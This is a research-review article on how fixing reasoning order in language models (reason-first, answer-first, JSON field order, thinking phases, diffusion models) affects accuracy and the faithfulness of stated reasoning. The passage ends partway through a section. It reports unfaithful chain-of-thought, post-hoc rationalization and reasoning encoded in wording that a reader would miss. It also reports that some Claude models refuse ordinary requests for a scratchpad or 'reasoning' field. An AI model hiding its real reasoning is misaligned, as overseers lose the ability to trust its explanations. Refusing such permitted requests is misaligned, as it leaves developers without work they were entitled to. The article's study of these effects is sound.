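# Fixed reasoning order in language models: effects on accuracy, calibration and faithfulness

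## What is imposed, and how its effects are measured

A language model is a program that continues a text, and people who use one to answer questions often prescribe how it must reach the answer. Most commonly known is the chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before its answer. Users may also require the model to give reasons before conclusions, separate facts from assumptions, or write each step in a named field of a form. They do this to get more correct answers, more consistent answers, or reasons that a person can check, though a procedure can achieve one of these goals without the others.

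Take a short question. A train leaves London at 14:30 and reaches Paris 2 hours 20 minutes later; what time does the station clock in Paris show? A reason-first instruction makes the model print its reasoning before the answer:

> The journey ends at 16:50 London time. Paris is one hour ahead. Answer: 17:50.

An answer-first instruction reverses the parts:

> Answer: 17:50. The journey ends at 16:50 London time, and Paris is one hour ahead.

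A third prompt asks for JSON, a notation for labelled data that other software can read:

```json
{
  "facts": ["departs 14:30 London time", "takes 2 h 20 min", "Paris is one hour ahead"],
  "assumptions": ["the train runs on time"],
  "reasoning": "14:30 + 2:20 = 16:50 in London, or 17:50 in Paris",
  "answer": "17:50"
}
```

### Order, template and syntax

The three prompts differ in more than one respect. A prompt can fix the order of the parts, as the reason-first and answer-first versions do. It can fix the content of the reasoning through a reasoning template, which names the steps or parts the reasoning must contain (here, facts and assumptions). It can also fix the syntax, usually through an output schema, which specifies the output's fields, types and order. Many providers enforce schemas by constrained decoding, which at each step blocks every token that would break the required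 format. The format tax is accuracy with free-form output minus accuracy with a required format.

The JSON version differs from the answer-first version in order, template and syntax, so a difference in accuracy between them would not show which of the three was responsible. A cleaner comparison changes one at a time. Replacing the JSON with plain headings for facts and assumptions changes only the syntax. Reducing the JSON object to "reasoning" and "answer" fields removes the template, and swapping those two fields then tests the effect of order.

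Syntax can also change the order by accident. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Structured outputs*, the model outputs fields in the order of the schema's keys, and the guide's worked example places the steps before the final answer. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes the same rule, except that required fields come before optional ones, so a developer who lists an optional "reasoning" field above a required "answer" field gets the answer first. Google's Gemini models formerly sorted fields alphabetically by default, which put "answer" before "reasoning". Since Gemini 2.5 they have kept the schema's order, according to Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*. In *Output order in structured outputs*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user wanted the model to fill "reasoning" before "primary_categories" but got the reverse until they renamed "reasoning" to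 "explanation".

### How the model writes, and what thinking adds

Order matters because of the way most language models produce text. An autoregressive model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and predicts each token only from the text before it. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, give the standard formula for the probability of a whole text, which in expanded form is

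p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

With Q for the question, R for the reasoning and A for the answer, the two orders come to:

- reason-first: p(R | Q) × p(A | Q, R)
- answer-first: p(A | Q) × p(R | Q, A)

In the answer-first line, the term for the answer contains no R because the model has not yet written the reasoning, and nothing it writes afterwards can change the answer. The model then writes its reasoning with the answer already in its context, so a wrong answer can shape the reasoning. Yu and colleagues call this premature commitment.

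When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning can influence the answer, but it doesn't always. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that sampling the reasoning first does not imply a causal link. A model can also work towards an answer without writing any reasoning first, because it computes internally as it produces each token. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, candidate rhyme words were active inside the model before it began the second line.

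Some models run a separate reasoning phase, called thinking, before their visible output. The programmer Armin Ronacher stresses that this is ordinary, since developers train the model to write into a scratchpad before its final answer, and software routes that text into a separate stream. Like printed reasoning, thinking supplies earlier text on which the answer can depend. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* contrasts this with answering in a single pass, which allows no scratch work, no checking and no chance to change approach halfway. OpenAI likewise describes internal reasoning tokens that precede the response. According to its *Reasoning models*, some models also write visible text before and between stretches of thinking.

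When a thinking model follows an answer-first instruction, the order is question, thinking, answer, visible reasoning. The model may therefore have worked through the problem before giving the answer that the reader sees first. An output schema does not change this, because Anthropic applies the format's constraints only to the visible output, not to the thinking.

Some current models also restrict what a user can impose. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists requests for a scratchpad section before the answer, or for a "reasoning" field in JSON, among the common causes of refusals on several current Claude models. The JSON prompt for the Paris train might trigger such a refusal. Anthropic advises developers to ask instead for a short explanation or for the evidence behind a result.

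### What counts as an improvement

Five properties of an output can change when a user imposes a procedure.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of answers that are correct | The model gets 80 of 100 timetable questions right. |
| Consistency | Agreement among answers to one question across repeated runs and rewordings | Nine runs in ten end in 17:50, whether the question has "14:30" or "half past two". |
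| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct | Of the answers that carry "80% sure", 80% are right. |
| Faithfulness | Degree to which stated reasoning reflects what caused the answer | The output cites the time difference, and without it the model would have answered 16:50. |
| Plausibility | How convincing the reasoning looks to a reader, whether or not it is faithful | A traveller reads the sum and trusts it, whatever produced the answer. |

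A model can be consistent or well calibrated without being accurate. A model that gives the same wrong answer on every run is perfectly consistent, and one that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is well calibrated. Researchers usually summarize calibration as a single error figure, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

The word "faithfulness" has two uses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes input faithfulness, where the output stays true to what the user supplied, from reasoning faithfulness, where the written steps capture the model's decision process. Only reasoning faithfulness is relevant here. The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility goes back to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*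 (2026) restates it, defining plausibility as how well an explanation satisfies people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's internal reasoning.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks faithfulness into four conditions. First, the steps must be causally relevant. If someone negates "Paris is one hour ahead" and the model still answers 17:50, that step did not affect the answer. Second, the conclusion must causally depend on the stated reasoning, and not on something else, such as a hint in the prompt. Third, the reasoning must be complete and disclose every critical cause, though it need not describe each internal operation. Fourth, it should be sound, meaning that it follows the standards of correct reasoning. Barez and colleagues call the four jointly necessary, but they also grant that soundness is not strictly required, because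 a model can itself reason incorrectly. That seems right, because a definition that required soundness would mix faithfulness with accuracy. It would exclude a model that misreads the journey as 2 hours 30, writes that down and for that reason answers 18:00, even though its stated reasoning is faithful.

Another formulation treats the matter as a flow of information. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, and distinguish the path P → C → A from a shortcut P → A that bypasses the reasoning. A faithful chain has to meet three requirements:

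- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, so that little uncertainty about the answer remains for someone who has read the chain.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, so that the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the chain is known.
- Necessity: A depends causally on C, so that disturbing the chain changes the answer.

The requirements are logically independent. A chain can contain everything needed to derive the answer while the model takes the answer straight from the prompt. Jia and colleagues illustrate this shortcut with a misleading hint. The answer changes to match the hint, but the chain stays almost the same and never mentions it. Because reading transcripts cannot establish necessity, testing for it requires an intervention, a deliberate edit to the reasoning or to the model's internal state to see whether the answer changes.

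A correct answer can come with unfaithful reasoning. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude the sum 36 + 59 and traced the computation inside the model. They found two parallel paths, one that roughly estimated the total and one that determined its last digit, which together gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached the result, its explanation was the standard method of carrying the 1. Both the answer and the arithmetic in the explanation are correct, but the researchers did not find that procedure in the model. They asked for the explanation after Claude had answered, so the case does not show that reasoning written before an answer is equally unfaithful.

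Such direct views of the computation are rare, and researchers mostly rely on indirect tests. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rest on different assumptions, may capture different aspects of faithfulness and can give different results across tasks and models.

### Three accounts of why a procedure might help

If a prescribed procedure raises accuracy, or at least seems to improve responses, one explanation is that the written steps carry out computation that the model could not do at once. For example, when a model writes a sum from left to right, it must allow for carries from digits it has not yet written. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models use a rule of thumb that looks only one digit ahead. This works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for several, where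 the carries are more complex. Writing out partial sums would avoid this difficulty.

Another explanation is that the template helps by making the model gather evidence it would have skipped. In the Paris train example, the arithmetic is easy, and the likely mistake is to forget the time zone and answer 16:50. A "facts" field that prompts the model to write "Paris is one hour ahead" prevents this mistake, even if it doesn't make any calculation easier. The field is an example of an intermediate structure, which is a checklist, rubric, query or trace that a model fills in before its decision.

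The deflationary explanation is that the text only gives a neater justification for an answer already settled by other means, which is usually called post-hoc rationalization. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses "pre-committed answer" for an answer the model has determined before the chain begins. If this explanation is right, the procedure improves plausibility without changing accuracy.

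The accounts make different predictions about a model that does no separate thinking.

| Account | Reasoning removed | Reasoning edited | Reasoning moved after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Accuracy falls, most on problems with many dependent steps | A false intermediate result carries through to the answer | Accuracy falls about as far as with removal |
| Evidence-gathering | Accuracy falls where the model would overlook a fact; little changes if the list of facts stays | A false fact changes the answer; rewording the argument around it does not | The gain disappears if the facts move, and survives if only the argument moves |
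| Presentation | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same |

The evidence-gathering account also predicts that the template will lose its advantage if the user puts the overlooked fact into the question. The computation account does not predict this, because the model would still have to work through the same steps.

"Edited" covers several operations that test different things. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the probability of the original answer changes when the reasoning is removed, paraphrased, or replaced with text of equal length from an unrelated task. If the reasoning is a post-hoc rationalization, removing it should make little difference. If paraphrasing it lowers the probability, the model has been relying on the exact wording as a code that a reader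 would miss. If the irrelevant text works as well as the original, the model has used the extra room to compute without writing the computation down. In the last two cases, the computation account would be true but the reasoning would still be unfaithful, because the text helps produce the answer without showing the reader how the model reached it.

More than one account can hold for a single model. Lanham and colleagues found that the model they studied depended heavily on its written reasoning for some tasks and very little for others. The accounts can also mix within one response. Barez and colleagues describe a chain of thought that gives the hypotenuse of a right triangle as 16 instead of 13, then uses 13 to calculate the correct perimeter. Contrary to what the computation account would predict, the written error did not affect the answer, although the other steps may still have helped.

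An unchanged answer is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that can reach 17:50 without written steps may still use them when it has them. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers with and without the steps agreed mostly on questions where the model already leaned strongly towards an answer, while unfaithfulness was more common where it leaned weakly. This suggests that agreement is a poor sign of unfaithfulness, although researchers often take it to show that reasoning is post-hoc and therefore unfaithful. Post-hoc reasoning can also be faithful. If a model silently added the journey time and the time difference, then wrote down those same two steps, its account would be accurate.

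The test also has trouble distinguishing the two accounts in thinking models. When a user deletes such a model's visible reasoning or moves it after the answer, the earlier thinking stays in place, so the computation account and the presentation account both predict little or no loss. Users cannot turn thinking off on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic returns at most a summary of it, so an outside experimenter cannot separate the two accounts on these models by removing or rewriting the raw thinking.

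## Reasoning before the answer or after it: effects on accuracy

As the previous section set out, reason-first output has the probability p(R | Q) × p(A | Q, R) and answer-first output p(A | Q) × p(R | Q, A). Here Q covers the instructions as well as the question. For a single probability distribution over R and A the two products would be equal, since the chain rule lets either variable come first. Nothing makes them equal in a language model. Reasons followed by an answer and an answer followed by reasons are different texts, and the model assigns each its own probability. In reason-first output, the chance of a given answer is an average over all the reasoning that the model might write:

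p(A | Q) = Σ_R p(R | Q) × p(A | Q, R)

When a model answers before reasoning, it must work out the answer before it prints the first answer token. Its accuracy may be close to what it would be if it reasoned first when the question is easy, but the two can differ greatly when the question requires a long calculation.

After an autoregressive model prints an answer, later reasoning can only lead it to print a second one. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) made models answer first, and some responses contained an answer, an explanation and then a revised answer. Software that reads only the first answer would miss the revision.

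The instruction to explain is part of Q and precedes the answer in both orders, so asking for a later justification could change the answer even though the justification itself cannot.

### When steps help and when they hurt

Suppose a model must do five additions to find the total length of a journey. When it writes them out, it gets each one right 98% of the time, and any mistake makes the total wrong. If mistakes are independent, the total is right with probability 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904. If the model is right only 35% of the time when it states the total immediately, reasoning first would raise its accuracy by about 55 percentage points.

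Suppose the traveller sends a photograph of a train and asks whether it is a sleeper or a day train. The model is right 95% of the time when it answers immediately. A reason-first prompt makes it describe the windows, doors, paintwork and roof before it decides, and each description is right 97% of the time. If any wrong description leads to a wrong answer, accuracy falls to 0.97⁴ ≈ 88.5%.

In general, reasoning in n steps, each of reliability s, is more accurate than a direct answer of accuracy d when sⁿ > d. The sum could take up to 51 steps before a direct guess became more accurate, while for the photograph question a direct answer is already more accurate than two steps of reasoning. The formula somewhat underestimates the accuracy of chains of thought, since a model can still answer correctly after a mistake by noticing it or, as with the miscopied hypotenuse in the previous section,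 ignoring it. But it shows that the value of reasoning first depends on how good the model's direct answer is, as well as on how well it reasons.

### Answers forced ahead of the reasoning

The largest published accuracy losses from answering first are in arithmetic. Yu and colleagues built a test of 1,000 problems called ReasonOrderQA. In each problem, the model must find three or four numbers in a passage of about 1,000 tokens and use them to calculate a formula such as (X + Y) × Z. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, solved 91.8% of the problems when it reasoned first and 29.4% when it answered first, a relative drop of 68%. (The paper's abstract puts the largest drop at 67%.) The same model solved about 23% of the school word problems in GSM8K when it answered first.

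This is a small model from 2024 with no separate thinking phase. The answer-first prompt for ReasonOrderQA also moved the list of numbers found in the passage to the end, after both the answer and the reasoning. The model therefore had neither the list nor its working when it answered, so the result does not separate the computation account from the evidence-gathering account. Yu and colleagues found much smaller losses in diffusion models, which do not have to generate text from left to right.

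Newer and much larger models show the same weakness. Lei and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, and the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all with thinking switched off. In one condition, the models could write anything before the answer. In the other, the experimenters started the response with "The answer is" and an open box, so the model had to give its answer next.

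| Type of question | Free to reason visibly | Answer forced first | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 83.85% | 74.66% | 9.19 |
| Multiple choice | 77.68% | 59.93% | 17.75 |
| Open-ended | 83.78% | 32.76% | 51.01 |

A yes/no question gives the model a candidate answer to check, while an open question makes it construct one. In this comparison the open questions were also all mathematical, so the effects of question type and subject can't be separated. To keep the subject constant, Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers as yes/no and open questions. They tested Qwen3-32B again with thinking off, but without forcing the answer. It scored 77.8% on the originals, 78.9% on the yes/no version and 52.6% on the open version, and gave a bare answer to 62.5% of the yes/no questions and none of the open ones. Having a candidate answer therefore does seem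 to make direct answering easier.

The 51-point figure may overstate how much order alone lowers accuracy, because some models failed to handle the unusual prompt. Some left the first box empty or unclosed, and others put reasoning inside it.

Asking a model for a direct answer lowers accuracy less than forcing one, partly because models often reason anyway. When Lei and colleagues told models to answer "directly without any reasoning", accuracy on open questions fell by about 15 points on average, but 62% of the responses to those questions still contained visible reasoning. A small loss in accuracy may therefore mean that the model didn't follow the instruction. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that demanding the conclusion first can cancel the benefit of a reasoning template on a question about a car wash.

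### Tasks on which answering first did better

On some visual tasks, models are more accurate when they answer before reasoning. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (Hoque and Hossain, 2026) describes an entry to a competition in which a model sees a photograph from the Arab world and must pick which of three statements the image supports. Both false statements are culturally plausible. Moving the answer to the first line cut the error rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 9.2% to 5.0%. It cut that of the 3-billion-parameter version from 14.2% to 8.2%, which is lower than the larger model's error rate when it reasoned first.

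Hoque and Hossain's explanation is that the text a model writes about a false statement can influence its decision. If a model writes a fluent passage on why the hall in a picture could be an airport terminal, that passage is in its context when it chooses an answer and may outweigh what the picture shows.

Their item-by-item comparison suggests that the improvement is real. The 7-billion-parameter model changed its choice on 39 of 500 items. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error, eight introduced one, and two replaced one wrong choice with another. If the changes had been random, more of them would have been from one wrong choice to another.

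The effect also appeared in InternVL2, another model family, though it was weaker in the larger version. Error fell from 29.8% to 23.2% at 2 billion parameters and from 9.8% to 8.4% at 8 billion. Sixteen of the larger model's 500 reason-first outputs ended before reaching an answer, and excluding them shrinks that model's difference in error to less than one percentage point.

Results from the larger InternVL2 model also happen to test whether the later explanation matters. Under the plain answer-first prompt, the model typically wrote about 120 words. When Hoque and Hossain added a checklist of visual features, the model mostly did not follow it and gave only the answer on 451 of 500 items. Its error rate stayed at 8.4%, as expected if text after the answer does not affect the answer.

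Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, studied models that turn camera images into driving commands. They trained one version to decide without reasoning, one to reason and then decide, and one to decide and then explain. On navigation decisions, these versions scored 73.49%, 72.14% and 74.50% respectively on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Because each version was trained separately, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of output order. They also trained a single model on an equal mixture of both orders, which is a better test because the weights are identical. That model scored 71.71% when it reasoned first and 74.04% when it decided first.

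Two general video models gave similar results without retraining. When Lin and colleagues changed only the order requested in the prompt, answer-first output scored 1.1 to 4.1 points higher in all six comparisons.

Lin and colleagues say the problem arises because the written reasoning comes between the image and the decision. To see how much the driving model relied on its reasoning, they replaced it with a fixed passage that always ended in a right turn. F1 fell from 72.14% to 11.84%, even though the model still had the correct image. For this model, a wrong description is enough to spoil the decision, as assumed in the photograph example.

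When shorter, more carefully organized reasoning replaced the original, the reason-first version's score rose to 73.85%, slightly above that of the version without reasoning.

The effect of reasoning first also depended on the stage of training. An early version of the driving model, with little knowledge of driving, gained about five points from it, while two later versions each lost a little over one. In the formula's terms, training had raised d, the accuracy of the direct answer, above the accuracy of answers given after written steps.

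Reasoning can improve accuracy on image tasks, though not on all of them. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports that a chain of thought has marginal or even negative effects on perception tasks. But in *AstroAlertBench* (2026), where models sort astronomical alerts into five classes, turning thinking on raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen3.5 model. Among the models that benefited, the bigger ones gained more. This need not contradict Lin and colleagues, whose "stronger" models were the same 7-billion-parameter network with more driving-related training. The frontier models in AstroAlertBench had much more capacity, and their developers had trained them to reason.

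### Field order in JSON schemas

Developers often set the order without noticing when they list the fields of an output schema. In *Structured outputs: don't put the cart before the horse*, Castillo (2024) gave GPT-4o reasoning puzzles from LiveBench and swapped the "reasoning" and "answer" fields. Accuracy was 46.67% with the reasoning first and 33.33% with the answer first. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (35% to 58% and 23% to 45%). However, GPT-4o answered the same questions under both schemas, and a paired test put the probability of a difference this large arising by chance below 1%.

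*Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?*, an undated blog post, describes a similar swap with different results. In its easy task, the model named the style of a painting. In its hard task, the model had to turn the style into a number, add two and pick the string with that many letters from a list.

| Model | Easy, reason-first | Easy, answer-first | Hard, reason-first | Hard, answer-first |
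|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50.40% | 52.27% | 6.47% | 7.77% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.15% | 45.56% | 10.17% | 3.85% |
| GPT-4o | 51.03% | 49.60% | 6.84% | 6.96% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.13% | 42.05% | 7.87% | 6.07% |

Order made little difference on the easy task, which requires recognition and hardly any calculation. Reasoning first would be expected to help on the hard task, and it raised GPT-4.1-mini's score by about six points, but the other models' scores barely changed. All scores on the hard task were so low that the models must have failed at most of the counting in either order, and the post gives no confidence intervals. The results are therefore weak evidence that order is unimportant in general, but they do show that putting a "reasoning" field first does not guarantee higher accuracy.

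A more serious problem arose in Google's Gemini interface, where the alphabetical sorting mentioned in the previous section turned reason-first schemas into answer-first ones without warning. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, Castillo (2024) discovered this while investigating why Gemini 1.5 Flash lost more than ten points on every task when it had to follow a schema. In a check of 100 randomly generated schemas, the keys were in alphabetical order every time. Renaming "answer" to "solution", which comes after "reasoning" in the alphabet, restored the reason-first order.

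With that change and some improvements to the prompts, the model scored 93.03% on GSM8K with a schema and 93.71% in free text. Tam and colleagues had earlier measured 47.78% with a schema and 89.33% in free text. The free-text score rose by only four points, so better prompts are unlikely to account for the 45-point rise with a schema. Some of that rise may still reflect invalid outputs in the earlier study rather than worse answers.

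Other developers found the same fault. In *Output order in structured outputs*, the forum thread cited earlier, users recommended prefixing field names, as in "a_reasoning", to force the order. One user who had moved a production prompt from OpenAI's models reported that the sorting wrecked the output. Google announced its fix in November 2025.

An interface can also leave no room for reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini answered 51% of hard mathematics problems correctly in a loosely constrained JSON mode, but 10% when it had to reply with a function call that had no place for its reasoning.

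### What a step-by-step instruction adds

Before models had a thinking phase, users asked for reasoning with an instruction such as "think step by step". *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) examined when this helped by pooling published results and running 14 models on 20 datasets. The instruction improved accuracy a great deal in mathematics and logic and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, it made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Much of the gain came from carrying out symbolic steps more accurately, though a dedicated symbolic solver did better still. This fits the computation account, because the instruction helped most on problems that involved calculation.

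The instruction still has a large effect on a frontier model with thinking switched off. In *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), a simple request for visible step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5.6-sol's score on problems from HMMT, a demanding mathematics competition for schools, from 39.4% to 60.6%. Lei and colleagues found that "Think step by step" brought back visible reasoning in most of the models they tested with thinking off. GPT-5.4, the main exception, still mostly gave answers without reasoning to yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

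For models without such training, the instruction to reason first is less reliable. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that asking Llama 3.1 to reason first lowered its accuracy at predicting which research ideas would succeed from 30.02% to 27.38%. On a second, independently built test set, reasoning first raised its accuracy from 12.80% to 36.29%. The results differ so much between two tests of the same task that neither is strong evidence about Llama 3.1 in general. Qwen3's thinking mode raised its accuracy on the first test by about five points, and GPT-5 improved with each increase in its thinking budget, though by less each time.

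Thinking before answering doesn't always improve accuracy. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as recognizing palindromes. Qwen3.6-27B did worse on palindromes with thinking on, and Gemma4-31B performed about equally well in both modes. The paper interprets this to mean that on tasks a model has nearly mastered, a long chain of thought adds more opportunities for error than it removes.

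These comparisons measure what reasoning adds to a model that would otherwise answer immediately, not what a step-by-step instruction adds to a model that is already thinking. The instruction probably adds less to a thinking model, and putting the answer first should reduce its accuracy only slightly, because the model thinks before giving a visible answer in either order. Lei and colleagues forced answers only with thinking off, so the large losses they found do not apply to a thinking model's default settings.

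### Asking for reasons afterwards

Asking a model to justify its answer afterwards can improve accuracy, even though the justification cannot influence an answer already given. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) prompted 13 models on nine benchmarks, either for the answer alone or for an immediate answer followed by a justification. Requesting the justification raised accuracy in 99 of the 117 combinations of model and benchmark.

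The gains were mostly small in absolute terms. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 13.22% to 16.83% on one set of HMMT problems, and GPT-5.4-mini from 52.62% to 52.99% on GSM8K. Sin and colleagues report a mean relative improvement of 15.57%, but a small absolute gain is a large relative gain when the starting score is low. For example, Llama 3.1 8B doubled its score on the same HMMT set, from 1.44% to 2.88%.

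Even though a justification written after the answer comes too late to help, asking for one may improve accuracy because the model reads the request before answering. Sin and colleagues suggest that while a model produces one token, it already computes some information for later ones, so preparing to justify an answer may improve the answer. They also compared other requests on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Average accuracy was 32.59% when the prompt asked for a summary after the answer, 34.53% for a confidence rating and 35.88% for a justification. Some of the benefit therefore seems specific to having to give reasons, although the differences are modest.

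*Post-Reasoning* does not compare this method with reasoning first, and the method is no substitute for reasoning first on hard calculations. Its practical advantage is speed, because a program can stop the model as soon as the answer appears. In Lin and colleagues' driving system, a decision takes three tokens and the explanation about 130, so the decision is available roughly 44 times sooner than if the explanation came first. Sin and colleagues also report that the method combines well with thinking in open models, and with low-effort thinking in proprietary ones.

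### Training on reasons placed after the answer

Reasons that follow the answer can have a larger effect during training, when they change the model's weights and therefore p(A | Q). Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, studied distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. They trained GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B on three sets of commonsense questions, using explanations written by a larger Mistral model. Models trained with explanations before the correct answer were more accurate than those trained without explanations. Placing the explanations after the answer raised accuracy further for every model on every set. On one set, for example, GPT-2 scored 63.11% without explanations, 67.20% with explanations before the answer and 70.92% with them after it.

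Explanations seem to help the small models by associating the question and answer with relevant words, such as "friction" and "rougher" in a question about surfaces. The models were not learning to reason through the explanations. When Wadhwa and colleagues shuffled the words of each explanation, GPT-2's score dropped only to 69.56% in the answer-first version. It fell to 34.56% in the reason-first version, presumably because the model had to produce the shuffled words before answering. A few key words from each explanation worked as well as the whole explanation. Extra computation does not fully explain the benefit, since meaningless filler tokens before the answer also helped GPT-2, but less than real explanations did.

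Sin and colleagues extended the idea by training models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on about 3,500 mathematics problems, correcting them only on the tokens of the justification, not on the answer. The trained models' direct answers still beat the untrained models' direct answers in about 91% of comparisons, and the prompt-only method in about 73%. One model, Mistral-Small, scored 45.17% on GPQA after training on its own justifications, against 36.40% after training on those of a stronger model.

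In Lin and colleagues' work, the version trained to decide and then explain also outperformed the one trained without explanations, by about one point in driving. In a robot-handling test, it succeeded 69.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the version trained without explanations and 67.1% for the version that reasoned before acting. However, Sin and colleagues cite two earlier studies of vision tasks in which models trained to answer first and explain afterwards did worse than models trained with no reasoning.

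## Models that do not write from left to right

The large losses from answer-first prompts in the previous section come from autoregressive models. A masked diffusion model, by contrast, can fill in the end of a response before the beginning, so researchers can keep the layout fixed and change only the order in which the model fills it in.

### How a masked diffusion model fills in a response

LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters, is the one that most of these experiments use. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained it by hiding random tokens in ordinary text and having it predict them. It writes a response as follows:

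1. The software fixes a length in advance and gives the model a canvas of that many masked (blank) positions.
2. The model reads the question and the whole canvas and predicts a token for every blank at once.
3. The software keeps the predictions with the highest probability and turns the rest back into blanks.
4. The model predicts again with the kept tokens in view, and the cycle repeats until no blanks remain.

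Under the usual settings a kept token never changes again, and from that moment the model has committed it. If the software keeps one token per step and always takes the likeliest, the next position to fill is

i* = argmaxᵢ maxᵥ pᵢ(v | Q, x)

where x is the canvas so far and pᵢ(v | Q, x) is the probability of token v at blank i. Nothing in the formula refers to where i stands on the page. A reason-first response about the Paris train could therefore develop like this (treating each time as one token):

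```
early:   The journey ___ at _____ London ____. Paris __ one hour _____. Answer: _____.
later:   The journey ends at _____ London time. Paris is one hour ahead. Answer: 17:50.
last:    The journey ends at 16:50 London time. Paris is one hour ahead. Answer: 17:50.
```

A reader would assume that 16:50 led to 17:50, but the model committed 17:50 first. If R₁ is the reasoning committed before the answer and R₂ the reasoning committed after it, the probability of the response is roughly

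p(R₁ | Q) × p(A | Q, R₁) × p(R₂ | Q, R₁, A)

In an autoregressive model, the split depends on the layout, because R₂ is empty when the reasoning comes first and R₁ is empty when the answer comes first. In a diffusion model, the split can differ between responses to the same prompt. Developers can limit this variation by making the model fill in the canvas in blocks from left to right.

### Small losses under answer-first prompts

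Yu and colleagues gave LLaDA and the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B the same prompts, which asked for either the reasoning or the answer first. On GSM8K, LLaDA's accuracy fell by only 4% in relative terms when the answer came first. The paper's abstract gives LLaDA's largest relative drop as 14%, but one of the paper's tables shows a 17% drop on ReasonOrderQA, from 69.0% to 57.3%. Qwen's relative drop on ReasonOrderQA was four times as large, although Qwen was still much more accurate than LLaDA when it reasoned first.

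Dream, a diffusion model built from an autoregressive one, lost more than LLaDA on GSM8K, with a gap of 46%. Its gap was 11% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 16% on ReasonOrderQA. Yu and colleagues suggest that Dream kept some of the autoregressive model's left-to-right tendencies.

LLaDA's robustness seems to come from its rule of first filling in the positions it is most confident about. ReasonOrderQA has formulas at four levels of difficulty. The harder the formula, the less confident LLaDA was in its answer and the later it filled the answer in. The table gives the average step, out of 256, at which LLaDA finished filling in the answer.

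| Formula | Confident positions first | Forced left to right | Approximate accuracy, confident positions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10.1 | 10.0 | 99% |
| X + Y − Z | 12.8 | 10.1 | 55% |
| (X + Y) × Z | 63.1 | 11.9 | 35% |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 203.1 | 13.4 | 1% |

LLaDA solved only one of 109 problems on the hardest formula, despite the 203 steps, and it committed that answer earlier than it typically committed the wrong ones. A late answer on this formula is a sign that the model never became confident. Early answers were unreliable on X + Y − Z, where LLaDA committed its answers almost as early as on plain addition but got nearly half of them wrong.

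The comparison with left-to-right filling is more useful because both conditions use the same weights and prompt. Under the answer-first prompt, LLaDA scored 57.3% when it could fill high-confidence positions first and 47.2% when it had to fill positions from left to right.

### Answers committed before the reasoning above them

A model that does not write from left to right can settle on its answer before its reasoning, even when the prompt asks for the reasoning first. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) recorded the step at which each token became permanent, then compared the answer's step with the median step for the reasoning tokens printed above it. Below, an "early answer" is one that became permanent before that median step.

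Yeom and colleagues gave LLaDA 1,069 GSM8K questions, with 512 blank positions to fill for each. One prompt only told the model how to word its final answer, and the other added "Let's think step by step". In a check on 250 other questions, nearly all responses to either prompt contained reasoning, and its length was about the same under both. They also ran both prompts with a restriction they call frontier gating, which lets the model commit a token only within 16 positions of the leftmost blank.

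| Prompt | Early answers, free order | Accuracy, free order | Accuracy, gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the answer only | 15.9% | 76.9% | 82.5% |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 24.5% | 74.3% | 83.2% |

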